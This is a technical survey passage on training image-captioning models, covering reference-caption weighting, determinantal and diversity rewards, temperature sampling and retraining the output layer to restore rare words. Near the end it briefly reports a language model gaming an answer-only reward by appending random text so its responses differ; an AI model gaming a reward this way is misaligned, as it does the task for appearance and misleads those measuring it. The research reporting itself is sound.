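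The three other captioning models gained less from the weights. The weights raised CIDEr scores after CIDEr training by 0.3 points for FC, 0.5 for Att2in and 1.1 for UpDown, and raised R@1 by 0.3 to 1.2. All three models still had a lower R@1 than after ordinary cross-entropy training, so the weights recovered only part of the R@1 lost during CIDEr training.

CIDErBtw probably overstates the benefit, because the weights push the model towards references that score well on that metric. For the Transformer trained only with cross-entropy, the weights improved CIDErBtw from 81.0 to 75.4 (lower is better), the largest change for any model, but raised R@1 only from 21.5 to 21.8.

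### The local-optimum explanation

The rise in CIDEr is surprising because the ordinary reward is already CIDEr. CIDEr gives rare words more weight, so Wang and colleagues ask why training on it doesn't lead models to use them. They speculate that training gets stuck in a local optimum, where any small change lowers the reward even though a quite different model would score higher. They think this happens because equal weights encourage words that match all the references, and because regularisation, which keeps a network's parameters small, favours a small vocabulary. If so, unequal weights would reward more varied words and move training out of the local optimum.

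The first cause doesn't describe a trap. If common words earn the most CIDEr because they match every reference, moving away from them should lower the score. In a trap, more specific captions would score higher, but the model rarely samples them. Such captions do exist, for example those with a detail that two of the five writers mention.

The step-by-step results also fit a simpler explanation. The weights raised the Transformer's CIDEr by 2.3 points after cross-entropy training, and the gain was still 2.3 points after further training on the ordinary CIDEr reward. It seems that the weights produced a better model in the first stage and the second stage preserved its lead. A better starting point could also help training avoid a local optimum, but that isn't needed to explain the gain.

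As in Luo and colleagues' experiments, the baseline may have had room to improve. In *Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning*, Honda, Watanabe and Matsumoto (2022) reran the weighting on a Transformer that already had a CIDEr score of 127.7, and the score rose by only half a point.

The weights do have to come from suitable images. In the 2022 journal version, *On Distinctive Image Captioning via Comparing and Reweighting*, Wang and colleagues tried other ways of choosing them:

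| Source of the weights | CIDEr | CIDErBtw |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 125.1 | 86.7 |
| Five similar images | 128.1 | 84.7 |
| One similar image | 125.5 | 86.2 |
| The target image's own other references | 125.5 | 86.2 |
| Five random images | 123.7 | 86.4 |

Captions of random images have little in common with the target's references beyond everyday phrases, so weights based on them are close to noise, which lowered CIDEr by 1.5 points. Simply favouring the reference that differs most from the other four barely helped either, perhaps because an odd caption is not necessarily informative. The choice of retrieval model mattered much less. Using CLIP or two other models instead of VSE++ to find similar images gave a CIDEr between 127.8 and 128.1.

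### What people noticed

The weighted model often adds a colour, a number or a background. "A man in a suit and tie" became "a man in a black suit wearing a red tie", and a stop sign "on the side of a road" became one "on the side of a city street at night". The model also described a yellow train as being under a bridge when it wasn't.

Wang and colleagues tested whether such details help people tell similar images apart, using 50 pairs of similar images and 20 graduate students with no experience of captioning research. In the forced-choice test, the students picked the right image for 68.7% of the ordinary UpDown model's captions and 74.3% of the weighted model's. For the Transformer, the figures were 75.2% and 79.6%.

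The 2020 paper gives these gains as 5.6% and 14.4%. The first figure is the difference in percentage points, but that difference is 4.4 for the Transformer, so 14.4 is almost certainly a misprint. The journal version supports this reading, since it reports 75.2% for the ordinary Transformer and 79.8% for the extended method, and Wang and colleagues give the gain there as 4.6%.

Both gains pass the paper's significance tests, but there were only 50 captions per model, as in the later six-image test. A gain of 4.4 points amounts to each person getting about two more images right, so a few lucky captions could produce it.

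The students also compared captions from the ordinary and weighted versions side by side. For the two captioning models, they judged the weighted version more distinctive 69% and 72% of the time, and more accurate 59% and 63% of the time. These preferences are clearer than the forced-choice results, but a reader may call a caption distinctive because it contains more detail, even if the detail doesn't help tell two images apart.

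The weighted Transformer's 79.6% is also higher than the scores of two older methods, DiscCap (73.9%) and CL-Cap (75.8%). But this gap reflects the captioning model as well as the training objective, since the ordinary CIDEr-trained Transformer already reached 75.2%. The journal version reports identical scores for its extended method in this comparison, so they are probably the 2020 results under a new name.

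### Rare words and captions of similar images

The journal version adds two changes to the cross-entropy stage. One gives more weight to rare words. Wang and colleagues rank all 9,487 words in the vocabulary from most to least frequent and multiply the loss for a word of rank $f$ by

$$w(f) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f \le 5000,\\[2pt] 1 + \dfrac{f-5000}{4487} & \text{if } f > 5000. \end{cases}$$

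A word of rank 7,000 has a weight of about 1.45, and the rarest word has a weight of 2.

The other change uses the reference captions of the five similar images as negative examples. With $c_i^k$ for the $i$th reference of the $k$th similar image and $w_i^k$ for its weight, the loss becomes

$$L = \sum_{i} w_i\, L(c_i) \;-\; \alpha_{NS} \sum_{k}\sum_{i} w_i^k\, L(c_i^k),$$

where $\alpha_{NS}$ is between 0.02 and 0.10. These captions are harder to reject than Dai and Lin's random ones. But unlike Dai and Lin's objective, this one doesn't weaken the update for a wrong caption that has become improbable, which is a good reason to keep $\alpha_{NS}$ small. The two sums also work against each other on shared words, since "living room" is in both the right and the wrong captions. Wang and colleagues suspect that this overlap confuses the model.

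With cross-entropy training alone, rare-word weights raised the Transformer's CIDEr from 112.4 to 113.2, and the negative examples raised it to 114.0. After CIDEr training, the benefit nearly disappears:

| Transformer with CIDEr training | CIDEr | CIDErBtw | R@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption weights and penalty | 127.8 | 82.7 | 26.5 |
| With rare-word weights | 128.1 | 83.0 | 26.5 |
| With negative examples as well | 128.2 | 82.9 | 26.7 |
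| Full method, as reported in the main results | 128.5 | 84.0 | 25.8 |

The last two rows appear to describe the same method, yet they differ by 1.1 points in CIDErBtw and 0.8 in R@1. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference, which is larger than the effect of either addition on these two measures.

The clearest change is in vocabulary, as the full method used 17% more distinct words on the test images than the ordinary CIDEr-trained Transformer. Training takes moderately longer, at 31.5 minutes instead of 18.9 for an epoch of cross-entropy training and 110.6 minutes instead of 102.6 for an epoch of CIDEr training. Captioning a new image takes the same time as before.

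### Weighting references by what they entail

References can also differ in how much they say, which one can judge without looking at any other image. Shi, Liu and Zhu (2021), in *Enhancing Descriptive Image Captioning with Natural Language Inference*, start from entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "A living room with furniture and a Persian rug" entails "a living room with furniture", but not the other way round, so the first caption is the more detailed one. Their method has four steps:

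1. A language model, BERT, trained on about 250,000 labelled sentence pairs, predicts for every ordered pair of an image's references whether one entails the other.
2. If the entailment holds in only one direction, the method draws a link from the less detailed caption to the more detailed one. Paraphrases and unrelated captions get no link.
3. PageRank, the algorithm designed to rank web pages by the links between them, scores each caption by how often a random walk along the links visits it. The scores, scaled to add up to 1, are the weights $q(c_i)$.
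4. Cross-entropy training samples references in proportion to $q(c_i)$, and the CIDEr reward becomes $\sum_i q(c_i)\,\mathrm{CIDEr}(c, c_i)$.

A setting called damping controls how unequal the weights are. It is the probability that the walk follows a link instead of jumping to a random caption. Shi and colleagues use a damping value of 0.95 for cross-entropy training, which, with five references and a single link, gives the more detailed caption a weight of 0.33 and each of the others 0.17. For the CIDEr reward they use 0.1, which gives weights of 0.22 and 0.20, close to the equal weights of ordinary training. Shi and colleagues found that these settings worked best, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that the weights matter more in the first stage.

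To check the premise, three people compared 500 pairs of references from 50 images. In 208 pairs, a majority found one caption more informative, and in 164 of these the more informative caption also entailed the other. Entailment is therefore a good sign of greater detail, but it covers only about a third of all pairs. If one caption mentions a Persian rug and the other mentions brown walls, neither entails the other, and the method cannot prefer one.

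Shi and colleagues tested the weights on ATTN, a captioner with attention to image regions, and on the stronger AoANet. The retrieval pool has only 1,000 images, so R@1 is much higher than in Wang and colleagues' tests. Each cell gives the score without the weights, then with them.

| Model and training | CIDEr | R@1 |
|---|---|---|
| ATTN, cross-entropy | 108.9 → 112.1 | 42.8 → 48.2 |
| ATTN, CIDEr reward | 117.4 → 120.1 | 40.8 → 44.9 |
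| ATTN, CIDEr and retrieval reward | 115.4 → 118.3 | 46.5 → 48.1 |
| AoANet, cross-entropy | 118.4 → 119.1 | 54.1 → 58.2 |
| AoANet, CIDEr reward | 128.7 → 129.8 | 54.3 → 56.3 |

Both scores rose in every row. With 1,000 captions, only the first gain in R@1 is more than two standard errors, but five gains in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance. The third row uses Luo and colleagues' retrieval reward with λ = 1, so the weights can also raise scores when training already uses a retrieval reward.

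The direction of the entailment seems to matter. When Shi and colleagues built AoANet's graph from word overlap instead, CIDEr was 128.3 and R@1 was 54.0, slightly below the unweighted model. Picking the most detailed of three captions generated by ordinary ATTN raised R@1 by only 0.7, because those captions differed too little in detail.

Three people rated captions of 100 test images from 1 to 5. Fidelity means how faithful the caption is to the image.

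| Training of ATTN | Fluency | Descriptiveness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr reward | 3.90 | 2.53 | 3.46 |
| CIDEr reward, with weights | 3.91 | 2.86 | 3.50 |
| CIDEr and retrieval reward | 3.52 | 3.08 | 3.28 |
| CIDEr and retrieval reward, with weights | 3.49 | 3.30 | 3.31 |

The retrieval reward added more detail than the weights did, but it made the captions less fluent and less faithful. The weights caused neither problem, presumably because the model still learned only from sentences that people had written about the image. For the same reason, weighting can't train the model to mention a detail that none of the five writers recorded.

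Weighting fixes, during training, how detailed the captions will be. *CaptionSmiths* (2025) lets users choose the level of detail after training. The model is trained with a number for how descriptive each reference caption is, and users can raise that number to get more objects and adjectives. At high settings, the model's captions retrieved their own images better than the reference captions did, though retrieval models had also scored machine captions higher than human ones in earlier tests.

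## Rewards for a varied set of captions

Weighting the reference captions can change which sentence a model prefers, but the model may still write that sentence every time. To get several different captions for one image, training has to keep the model's probability spread over many sentences or reward variety directly, and researchers have tried both. An alternative that takes less compute is to skip CIDEr training and sample from a cross-entropy model at a lower temperature, which researchers have found hard to outperform.

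### Why scoring captions one at a time narrows the output

Self-critical training maximises the expected reward for an image $I$,

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{c} p_\theta(c \mid I)\, r(c),$$

where the sum runs over all possible captions and $r(c)$ is the CIDEr score of one caption. The score of a caption doesn't depend on what else the model writes, so the highest value of $J$ comes from putting all the probability on the best caption. If one caption scores 120 and another 118, a model that uses each half the time averages 119, and a model that always uses the first averages 120. With the first as the greedy baseline, the second has a difference of −2 points, and training makes it less probable even though it is nearly as good.

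Shi, Li and Wang (2021), in *Partial Off-policy Learning*, describe a feedback loop in reward training. A caption that earns a positive reward becomes more probable, so the model samples it more often and training reinforces it again. As a result, the model samples other good captions less and less often.

Chen and Jin (2020), in *Better Captioning with Sequence-Level Exploration*, show that the expected reward is a form of precision, which is the share of captions in a set that are correct. Precision becomes the formula above when a score from 0 to 1 replaces the yes-or-no judgement of correctness, and the model's probability for each caption replaces membership of the set. The formula does not include recall, the share of all correct captions that the model covers. When they sampled five captions per input, reward training raised average CIDEr from 74.2 to 114.6, but it also raised mBLEU-4,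 which measures overlap within the set, from 0.06 to 0.81.

Their remedy adds a term for the expected distance $d$ between two captions of the same input:

$$\alpha \sum_{c} p_\theta(c)\, r(c) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{c}\sum_{c'} p_\theta(c)\, p_\theta(c')\, d(c,c').$$

The distance $d$ can be the number of edits needed to turn one caption into the other, or a measure based on BLEU. Chen and Jin report better scores on standard metrics and more variety. But they chose $d$ to measure differences in sentence structure, so the term rewards new wording even when it adds nothing about the picture.

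### Mixing cross-entropy with the CIDEr reward

A simpler fix is to keep the cross-entropy loss during reinforcement learning. In the study that introduced Self-CIDEr, Wang and Chan trained the Att2in and FC models on cross-entropy plus $\lambda$ times the CIDEr reward, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 or 20.

Cross-entropy resists the narrowing because the loss for a reference caption is $-\log p$, which grows without limit as the caption's probability approaches zero. Suppose an image has only two possible captions, each written by half the people, with CIDEr scores of 1.2 and 1.0. If $p$ is the probability of the first, training maximises

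$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln p + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-p) + \lambda\,\bigl[1.2\,p + 1.0\,(1-p)\bigr].$$

The best $p$ is 0.50 at $\lambda = 0$, 0.71 at $\lambda = 5$ and 0.89 at $\lambda = 20$. The second caption becomes rarer as $\lambda$ grows but never disappears, whereas maximizing the reward alone would drive $p$ to 1.

Wang and Chan sampled ten captions per image and plotted average CIDEr against Self-CIDEr. With $\lambda = 0$, a model's captions are diverse but inaccurate. Raising $\lambda$ moves the model along a curve towards the high accuracy and low diversity of ordinary CIDEr-trained models, and its captions start to repeat. Wang and Chan judged $\lambda = 5$ a good balance. It brought the models closer to human captions and about level with adversarial and variational autoencoder models, which are built for variety and take random numbers as an extra input.

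Wang and Chan also added Luo and colleagues' retrieval reward to the mixture, with weights as high as 50. This improved diversity and accuracy slightly, but they describe the result as generally "a local move" in the plot. A retrieval reward also scores one caption at a time, so it can change which caption scores highest but doesn't reward the model for producing more than one.

The weight of the CIDEr reward, $\lambda$, matters less if the model only writes one caption. With beam search, Att2in had a CIDEr score of 117.2 at $\lambda = 5$, 117.4 at 10 and 117.3 at 20. Over this range, $\lambda$ mostly changes the captions produced by random sampling.

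### The determinantal reward

In August 2019 the same researchers proposed a reward for the whole set. Wang and Chan (2019), in *Towards Diverse and Accurate Image Captions via Reinforcing Determinantal Point Process*, borrow from determinantal point processes, which are probability distributions over subsets of a collection. A subset gets a high probability if its members are good and unlike one another. The calculation for one image goes as follows:

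1. The model samples $m$ captions.
2. Each caption gets a quality $q_i$, its CIDEr against the image's reference captions.
3. Each pair gets a similarity $s_{ij}$, the CIDEr between the two captions on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. These numbers form an $m \times m$ matrix $L$ with entries $L_{ij} = q_i\, s_{ij}\, q_j$.
5. The aim of training is to make the determinant of $L$ large.

For two captions with similarity $s$,

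$$\det L = \det\begin{pmatrix} q_1^2 & q_1 q_2 s \\ q_1 q_2 s & q_2^2 \end{pmatrix} = q_1^2 q_2^2 - q_1^2 q_2^2 s^2 = (q_1 q_2)^2 (1 - s^2).$$

If the two captions are identical, $s = 1$ and the determinant is zero, however accurate they are. It is also zero if either caption has a CIDEr of zero. For larger sets, the determinant is the product of all the $q_i^2$ times the determinant of the similarity matrix. A single duplicate makes two rows of that matrix equal, so the product is zero. Self-CIDEr uses the same similarity matrix but penalizes duplicates less, because it adds the square roots of the eigenvalues instead of multiplying the eigenvalues.

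A true determinantal point process would also divide by a constant that covers every possible caption, of which there are about $10^{64}$ with 10,000 words and up to 16 positions. Wang and Chan leave this constant out because it doesn't depend on the model's parameters.

They don't use the determinant itself as the reward. The derivative of $\log\det L$ with respect to an entry of $L$ is the matching entry of the inverse matrix, and its sign shows whether that entry should grow or shrink. Wang and Chan keep only the sign:

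$$R(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \operatorname{sign}\bigl((L^{-1})_{ij}\bigr)\, L_{ij}\; p_\theta(c_i)\, p_\theta(c_j).$$

A small constant added to the diagonal makes sure the inverse exists when captions repeat.

For two captions, the diagonal signs are positive and the others negative. Leaving out the probabilities, the reward is $q_1^2 + q_2^2 - 2q_1q_2s$, and the update for the second caption is proportional to $q_2^2 - q_1q_2s$. A weaker caption therefore becomes more probable only if it is different enough from the stronger one. For example, if the first caption has a quality of 1.2, the second has a quality of 0.6, and their similarity is 0.7, the second gets 0.36 − 0.50 = −0.14 and becomes less probable. If their similarity is 0.2, it gets 0.36 − 0.14 = +0.22 and becomes more probable. When the model samples the same caption twice, the terms cancel and the update for each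 copy is zero.

The signed reward and the determinant can disagree about which pair is better:

| Pair | Qualities | Similarity | Determinant | Signed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1.2, 1.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearly identical | 1.2, 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Different, both accurate | 1.2, 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| Different, one inaccurate | 1.2, 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 1.46 |

The determinant is highest by a wide margin for the third pair, but the signed reward is highest for the fourth. The update for the inaccurate caption is small, at 0.05 compared with 1.40 for its partner, but the signed reward still protects accuracy less well than the determinant would.

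Neither version has a separate weight for diversity, which is instead controlled by the number of captions in the set, $m$. Increasing $m$ from two to seven raises the number of pairs to keep distinct from one to twenty-one.

### Variety gained and accuracy lost

Wang and Chan trained Att2in for 100 epochs with cross-entropy, then for 100 more with the new reward. At $m = 2$, the Self-CIDEr of ten random samples was about 0.4, compared with about 0.2 under ordinary CIDEr training, and average CIDEr was slightly higher. Larger values of $m$ increased diversity but lowered accuracy. The table shows CIDEr for a single beam-search caption and for the best of 10 or 20 random samples.

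| Captions per image in training | Single caption | Best of 10 | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 122.2 | 149.5 | 156.3 |
| 3 | 121.6 | 156.7 | 165.6 |
| 4 | 119.8 | 158.5 | 169.1 |
| 5 | 117.9 | 158.5 | 170.0 |
| 6 | 114.6 | 158.5 | 169.0 |
| 7 | 112.4 | 154.5 | 168.4 |

The single caption gets steadily worse as $m$ grows, while the best of 20 improves up to $m = 5$. A more varied set has more chances to include a caption close to the references. For comparison, the best of 20 scored 138.3 after ordinary CIDEr training, 121.6 after cross-entropy alone and 156.8 with the mixed objective at $\lambda = 10$. But finding the best caption requires the reference captions, so a user with a new photograph would have to pick it some other way.

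Wang and Chan also report a single-caption score of 122.2, up from 111.4 for self-critical training. The lower figure is the one Rennie and colleagues published for their own model, and later work scored higher with the ordinary reward. Luo and Shakhnarovich, for instance, report 121.1 for a CIDEr-trained attention model of the same type. Image features and training settings differ between the two studies, so it is safer to conclude only that the set-level reward at $m = 2$ did not reduce accuracy.

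Some of the variety in the sample captions is useful detail, and some is rewording or error. For a man photographing his meal in a diner, the CIDEr-trained model wrote "a man taking a picture of a pizza" almost every time. With $m = 5$, the model usefully added that he was in a restaurant, but it also alternated between "photo" and "picture" and sometimes called the man a woman. For a blurred photograph of children playing in a street, the $m = 2$ model consistently described a man with a kite in the street, while the $m = 6$ model also placed him on a beach and in the water. Self-CIDEr counts all of these changes as diversity, and it uses the same pairwise CIDEr that the reward trained the model to reduce.

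Wang, Wan and Chan (2022) also train directly on the diversity score in the journal version, *On Diversity in Image Captioning*, and add a way to select a subset of the generated captions.

### Lowering the temperature instead

Sampling at a temperature of 1 uses the model's word probabilities unchanged. A temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If three words have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The least likely word, which is more often a mistake, is then rarely sampled, but the second choice still comes up about one time in five.

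Wang and Chan had sampled their models only at a temperature of 1. Luo and Shakhnarovich compared the mixed objective with a cross-entropy model at lower temperatures, using five captions per image. Plain sampling at a temperature of 0.5 did better than the other settings on both AllSPICE and the CIDEr of the best caption.

They then looked for the best way to generate captions from the cross-entropy model. Top-K sampling draws only from the $K$ most probable words, and nucleus sampling draws only from the smallest group of words whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. Diverse beam search splits the beams into groups and penalises a group for repeating words from the others. Each row shows the settings with the highest AllSPICE.

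| Method | Average CIDEr | Best-of-five CIDEr | AllSPICE | Self-CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse beam search, temperature 1 | 91.9 | 141.3 | 27.1 | 0.754 |
| Beam search, temperature 0.75 | 107.3 | 144.4 | 26.1 | 0.588 |
| Top-K sampling, K = 3, temperature 0.75 | 92.1 | 136.5 | 25.8 | 0.736 |
| Nucleus sampling, total 0.8, temperature 0.75 | 92.9 | 136.6 | 25.7 | 0.744 |
| Plain sampling, temperature 0.5 | 94.1 | 136.4 | 25.5 | 0.717 |

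Diverse beam search scores highest on AllSPICE and Self-CIDEr, but it is the slowest method, and plain sampling scores only 1.6 points lower on AllSPICE. Ordinary beam search produces accurate captions that resemble one another.

None of these methods brought the CIDEr-trained model up to the level of the cross-entropy model. Top-K sampling helped it more than the other sampling methods did, probably by cutting off the noisy tail of unlikely words. The results on Flickr30k were similar.

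### Adversarial training as a rival

Adversarial training predates both of Wang and Chan's methods. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the captioning model's sentences from human ones, while the captioning model learns to produce sentences that the discriminator classifies as human. If the captioning model always produces generic sentences, the discriminator can easily identify them, so this training should encourage variety. In the version that Shetty and colleagues published in 2017, the discriminator evaluates several captions of the same image together, which makes it a kind of set-level reward.

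Luo and Shakhnarovich compared that model's published results with those of their own cross-entropy model, using a version without attention to keep the comparison fair. The METEOR and SPICE scores are for the most probable of five sampled captions.

| Model | METEOR | SPICE | Div-1 | mBLEU-4 | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shetty and colleagues, before adversarial training | 26.5 | 18.6 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 1,460 |
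| Shetty and colleagues, adversarial | 23.6 | 16.6 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 2,671 |
| Cross-entropy, temperature 0.33 | 26.6 | 18.7 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 1,219 |
| Cross-entropy, temperature 0.6 | 25.9 | 18.1 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 2,093 |
| Cross-entropy, temperature 0.8 | 24.0 | 16.6 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 3,206 |

At a temperature of 0.6, the cross-entropy model matches the adversarial one on Div-1 and is clearly more accurate, though its vocabulary is smaller. At 0.8, it is at least as accurate and more varied on every measure. Shetty and colleagues found a large gain in diversity because they sampled their baseline at a temperature of one third, which limited its diversity.

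This is strong evidence against one adversarial model. A different adversarial model did well in Wang and Chan's plots. It takes a random vector as input and learns from a discriminator that works like a retrieval model. Luo and Shakhnarovich did not run the same test on this model.

Shi, Li and Wang did not test the determinantal reward, and Wang and Chan did not compare it with a cross-entropy model at a well-chosen temperature. The most useful comparison is therefore missing, but the published figures allow a rough one. At $m = 6$, the determinantal model had an average CIDEr of about 95 and was about as diverse as GMM-CVAE, a variational model with a Self-CIDEr of 0.71 in Shi, Li and Wang's results. Plain sampling at a temperature of 0.5 reached a CIDEr of 94.1 and a Self-CIDEr of 0.717. The two studies used different numbers of captions per image and probably different image features,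 but nothing in these figures indicates that the determinantal reward balances quality and diversity better than plain sampling. Its clearer advantage is at $m = 2$, where it doubles the diversity of a CIDEr-trained model without making its single caption worse.

### Keeping more captions in play

Later captioning work mostly looked for ways to stop the feedback loop that Shi, Li and Wang describe. Their method changes CIDEr training in two ways. For a random fraction $\epsilon$ of the images, the caption comes from a frozen copy of the model saved after cross-entropy training, which still produces varied sentences. The reward for these captions is max-CIDEr, the similarity to the closest reference caption instead of the average over all five.

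In the simplified case from the first section, adding one writer's rare word to a bland caption lowered its average similarity from 0.45 to 0.36. Under max-CIDEr, the same addition raises the score from 0.45 to 1, because the caption now matches that writer exactly. The model can therefore aim for any one of the five references instead of a point between them.

To correct for sampling from another model, the update multiplies the reward by $p_\theta(c)/q(c)$, the caption's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the frozen copy. This keeps the estimate unbiased, but a good caption that has become very unlikely under the model in training gets a very small weight.

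Shi, Li and Wang tested the changes on the UpDown model, separately and together:

| Training | Average CIDEr | Self-CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| CIDEr reward | 111.9 | 0.160 |
| With max-CIDEr only | 111.4 | 0.207 |
| With captions from the frozen copy only | 107.2 | 0.306 |
| Both, $\epsilon$ = 0.1 | 89.9 | 0.693 |
| Human captions | 84.5 | 0.888 |

The two changes together did far more than either alone, because varied samples help little if the reward favors bland captions, and a reward for variety has little effect if the model samples only one sentence. The balance between accuracy and diversity is very sensitive to $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, CIDEr was 111.9 and Self-CIDEr was 0.214, while at 0.9 they were 57.3 and 0.806.

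Shi, Li and Wang found that their method gave a better balance than the mixed objective or stopping CIDEr training early, but they sampled every model without adjusting the temperature. Luo and Shakhnarovich's plain sampling at a temperature of 0.5 scored 94.1 and 0.717, both higher than this method's 89.9 and 0.693. The captioning models differ, so the gap itself means little. Still, on these figures the method does not beat a single change to the sampling, as it should if it needs a second round of training.

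*Variational Transformer* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) changes only the baseline, using the midpoint between the highest and lowest rewards in a group of sampled captions. If five captions score 1, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the midpoint is 5, so the last four become more probable. If the baseline were the average score of the other captions, the caption that scored 6 would be compared with 6.25 and become less probable. On an ordinary Transformer, the midpoint baseline raised the share of different sentences in each set from 54.6% to 63.1% with no change in CIDEr, but Self-CIDEr fell from 0.385 to 0.373. On the paper's own model, Self-CIDEr rose from 0.433 to 0.449 and CIDEr fell by 0.9 points. The effect is probably so small because the baseline uses the captions' scores without comparing their wording.

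### Determinants return in language-model training

Recent caption rewards have largely returned to scoring each caption separately. The combined reward of Tang and colleagues, for example, is a single number for each caption, so even when a caption is longer and more accurate, the reward does not encourage the model to write a second, different one.

*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) applies the determinant to text-only language models, where reinforcement learning causes the same loss of variety. The method samples $k$ responses to a prompt and turns each into a vector with a text-embedding model. It then adds $\alpha \log\det L$ to the sum of the responses' ordinary rewards, where $L$ holds the similarities between the vectors. Replacing a word with a synonym should lower similarity less under the embeddings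 than under CIDEr, and $\alpha$ gives separate control over diversity, which the captioning version lacked.

The logarithm causes trouble because it falls towards minus infinity as two responses become identical. Wang and Chan had sidestepped this by keeping only signs. Chen and colleagues add the identity matrix $I$ to $L$ and credit each response with what it contributes to the set:

$$\log \frac{\det(L + I)}{\det(L_{-i} + I)},$$

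where $L_{-i}$ is the matrix without response $i$. For two responses with similarity $s$, this equals $\log\frac{4 - s^2}{2}$. It is 0.41 if they are identical and 0.69 if they have nothing in common, so a duplicate earns less but can't upset the training.

Chen and colleagues also show why a determinant can work better than an average distance of the kind Chen and Jin used. Suppose a model writes two unrelated captions and repeats each once. Four of the six pairs have a distance of 1 and two have a distance of 0, for an average of 0.67. Four different captions with a distance of 0.6 between every pair average only 0.60, so an average-distance reward is higher for the repeated captions. The determinant of the similarity matrix is 0 for the repeated captions and 0.48 for the four different ones. When they trained a model to recommend a city to visit, the average-distance reward led it to alternate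 mostly between two major cities, and the determinant produced the widest range.

On Dolly, a set of general instructions, the share of distinct words in ten responses rose from 0.24 to 0.28 compared with training on the reward alone, and the average quality score rose from 5.65 to 5.92. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score for a single answer fell from 76.8 to 76.3, but the score for the best of ten rose from 87.9 to 91.2. Captioning shows the same pattern at moderate values of $m$.

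Chen and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, and their model kept a better balance than the one trained on the reward alone. In captioning, though, the model before any reward training was the one that proved hard to beat. They also found that when the reward checked only the final answer, their model exploited it by answering correctly and then adding random text to make the responses differ. A captioning model could do something similar by adding a different irrelevant phrase to each copy of a safe caption, although CIDEr would penalise the extra words.

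Two papers from late 2026 continue in this direction. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) gives a language-model agent credit for each attempt at a task according to how much the determinant shrinks without it. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) uses a determinantal point process to define which sets of texts are probable, with a temperature that shifts the balance between quality and diversity. The paper reports that this temperature is essential and that 1 is rarely the best setting.

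## Restoring rare words, and what a fall in CIDEr means

CIDEr training narrows a model's vocabulary as well as its range of sentences. Honda and colleagues argue that this lost vocabulary is a major reason CIDEr-trained captions are so generic, and that about ten minutes of extra training, with no new reward, can restore much of it. After this training, captions identify their images better but score up to 25 points lower on CIDEr. Honda and colleagues maintain that the captions are no worse despite the lower scores. Whether they are right matters because most of the methods described so far also lower CIDEr when applied strongly.

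### How rare words disappear

Self-critical training can only reward words that the model samples. Honda and colleagues connect this to an earlier finding about text generation, that cross-entropy training already gives common words too much probability. The samples therefore contain mostly common words, and reinforcing them makes rare words even rarer through the feedback loop that Shi, Li and Wang describe.

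Suppose "docked" would suit a photograph of a boat, but the model gives the word a probability of only 0.001. If training samples one caption per image in each of 25 epochs, the word has about a 2.5% chance of ever being sampled for that image. Cross-entropy training avoids the problem because the reference caption supplies the word.

To check the diagnosis, Honda and colleagues sampled five captions for every training image. They sorted the vocabulary of 9,486 words by frequency in the human captions and divided it into 200 groups of about 47 words. The CIDEr-trained Transformer's captions used words from the most common groups far more often than the cross-entropy model's captions or the human captions did. Att2in and UpDown showed the same pattern. On the 5,000 test images, the CIDEr-trained Transformer used only 753 different words, UpDown 577 and Att2in 445.

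Reinforcement learning seems to have a similar effect on language models. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports that training models to reason eliminates valuable low-probability words. But *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) warns that a narrower distribution can also mean that training has removed errors or redundant wording. This seems to be partly what happens in captioning. A Transformer trained with cross-entropy alone used 935 different words, about a quarter more than the CIDEr-trained one, yet its R@1 was no higher (26.5 compared with 26.6). At least some of the words lost in CIDEr training weren't helping to identify images.

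### Retraining only the output layer

The last layer of a captioning model converts the decoder's internal state into a raw score for every word in the vocabulary. Honda and colleagues freeze everything before that layer and train it alone for one epoch on the reference captions. They borrowed the idea from image classification, where retraining only the final layer helps with rare classes. It can work for captions if the internal state still encodes that a boat is tied up, even though the output layer never selects "docked".

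The plain version of this fine-tuning uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The weighted version discounts words that the CIDEr-trained model was already sure of. It keeps a frozen copy of that model, with word probabilities $p_0$, and applies the loss to the product of the two models' probabilities:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p_\theta(w_t^*)\;p_0(w_t^*)^{\beta}}{\sum_{v}p_\theta(v)\;p_0(v)^{\beta}}.$$

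Here $w_t^*$ is the next word of the reference caption, $v$ runs over the vocabulary, and every probability depends on the image and the preceding words. The exponent $\beta$ sets the weight of the frozen copy.

Suppose that after "a boat" both copies start with probabilities of 0.90 for "sitting", 0.08 for "floating" and 0.02 for "docked". With $\beta = 1$, the products are 0.81, 0.0064 and 0.0004, and the formula rescales them to add up to 1. The update for the reference word's raw score is 1 minus its probability, and the weighted version uses the rescaled probability.

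| Word in the reference caption | Plain loss | Plain update | Weighted loss | Weighted update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sitting | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| docked | 3.91 | 0.98 | 7.62 | 1.00 |

The weighted loss for "docked" is about twice the plain loss, but the update hardly changes because the plain update was already close to its maximum. At first, the weighting works mainly by shrinking the updates for common words, here by a factor of twelve. Later, it also keeps raising the probabilities of rare words for longer. Once the trained copy gives "docked" a probability of 0.50, the plain update has fallen to 0.50, while the weighted update is still about 0.98.

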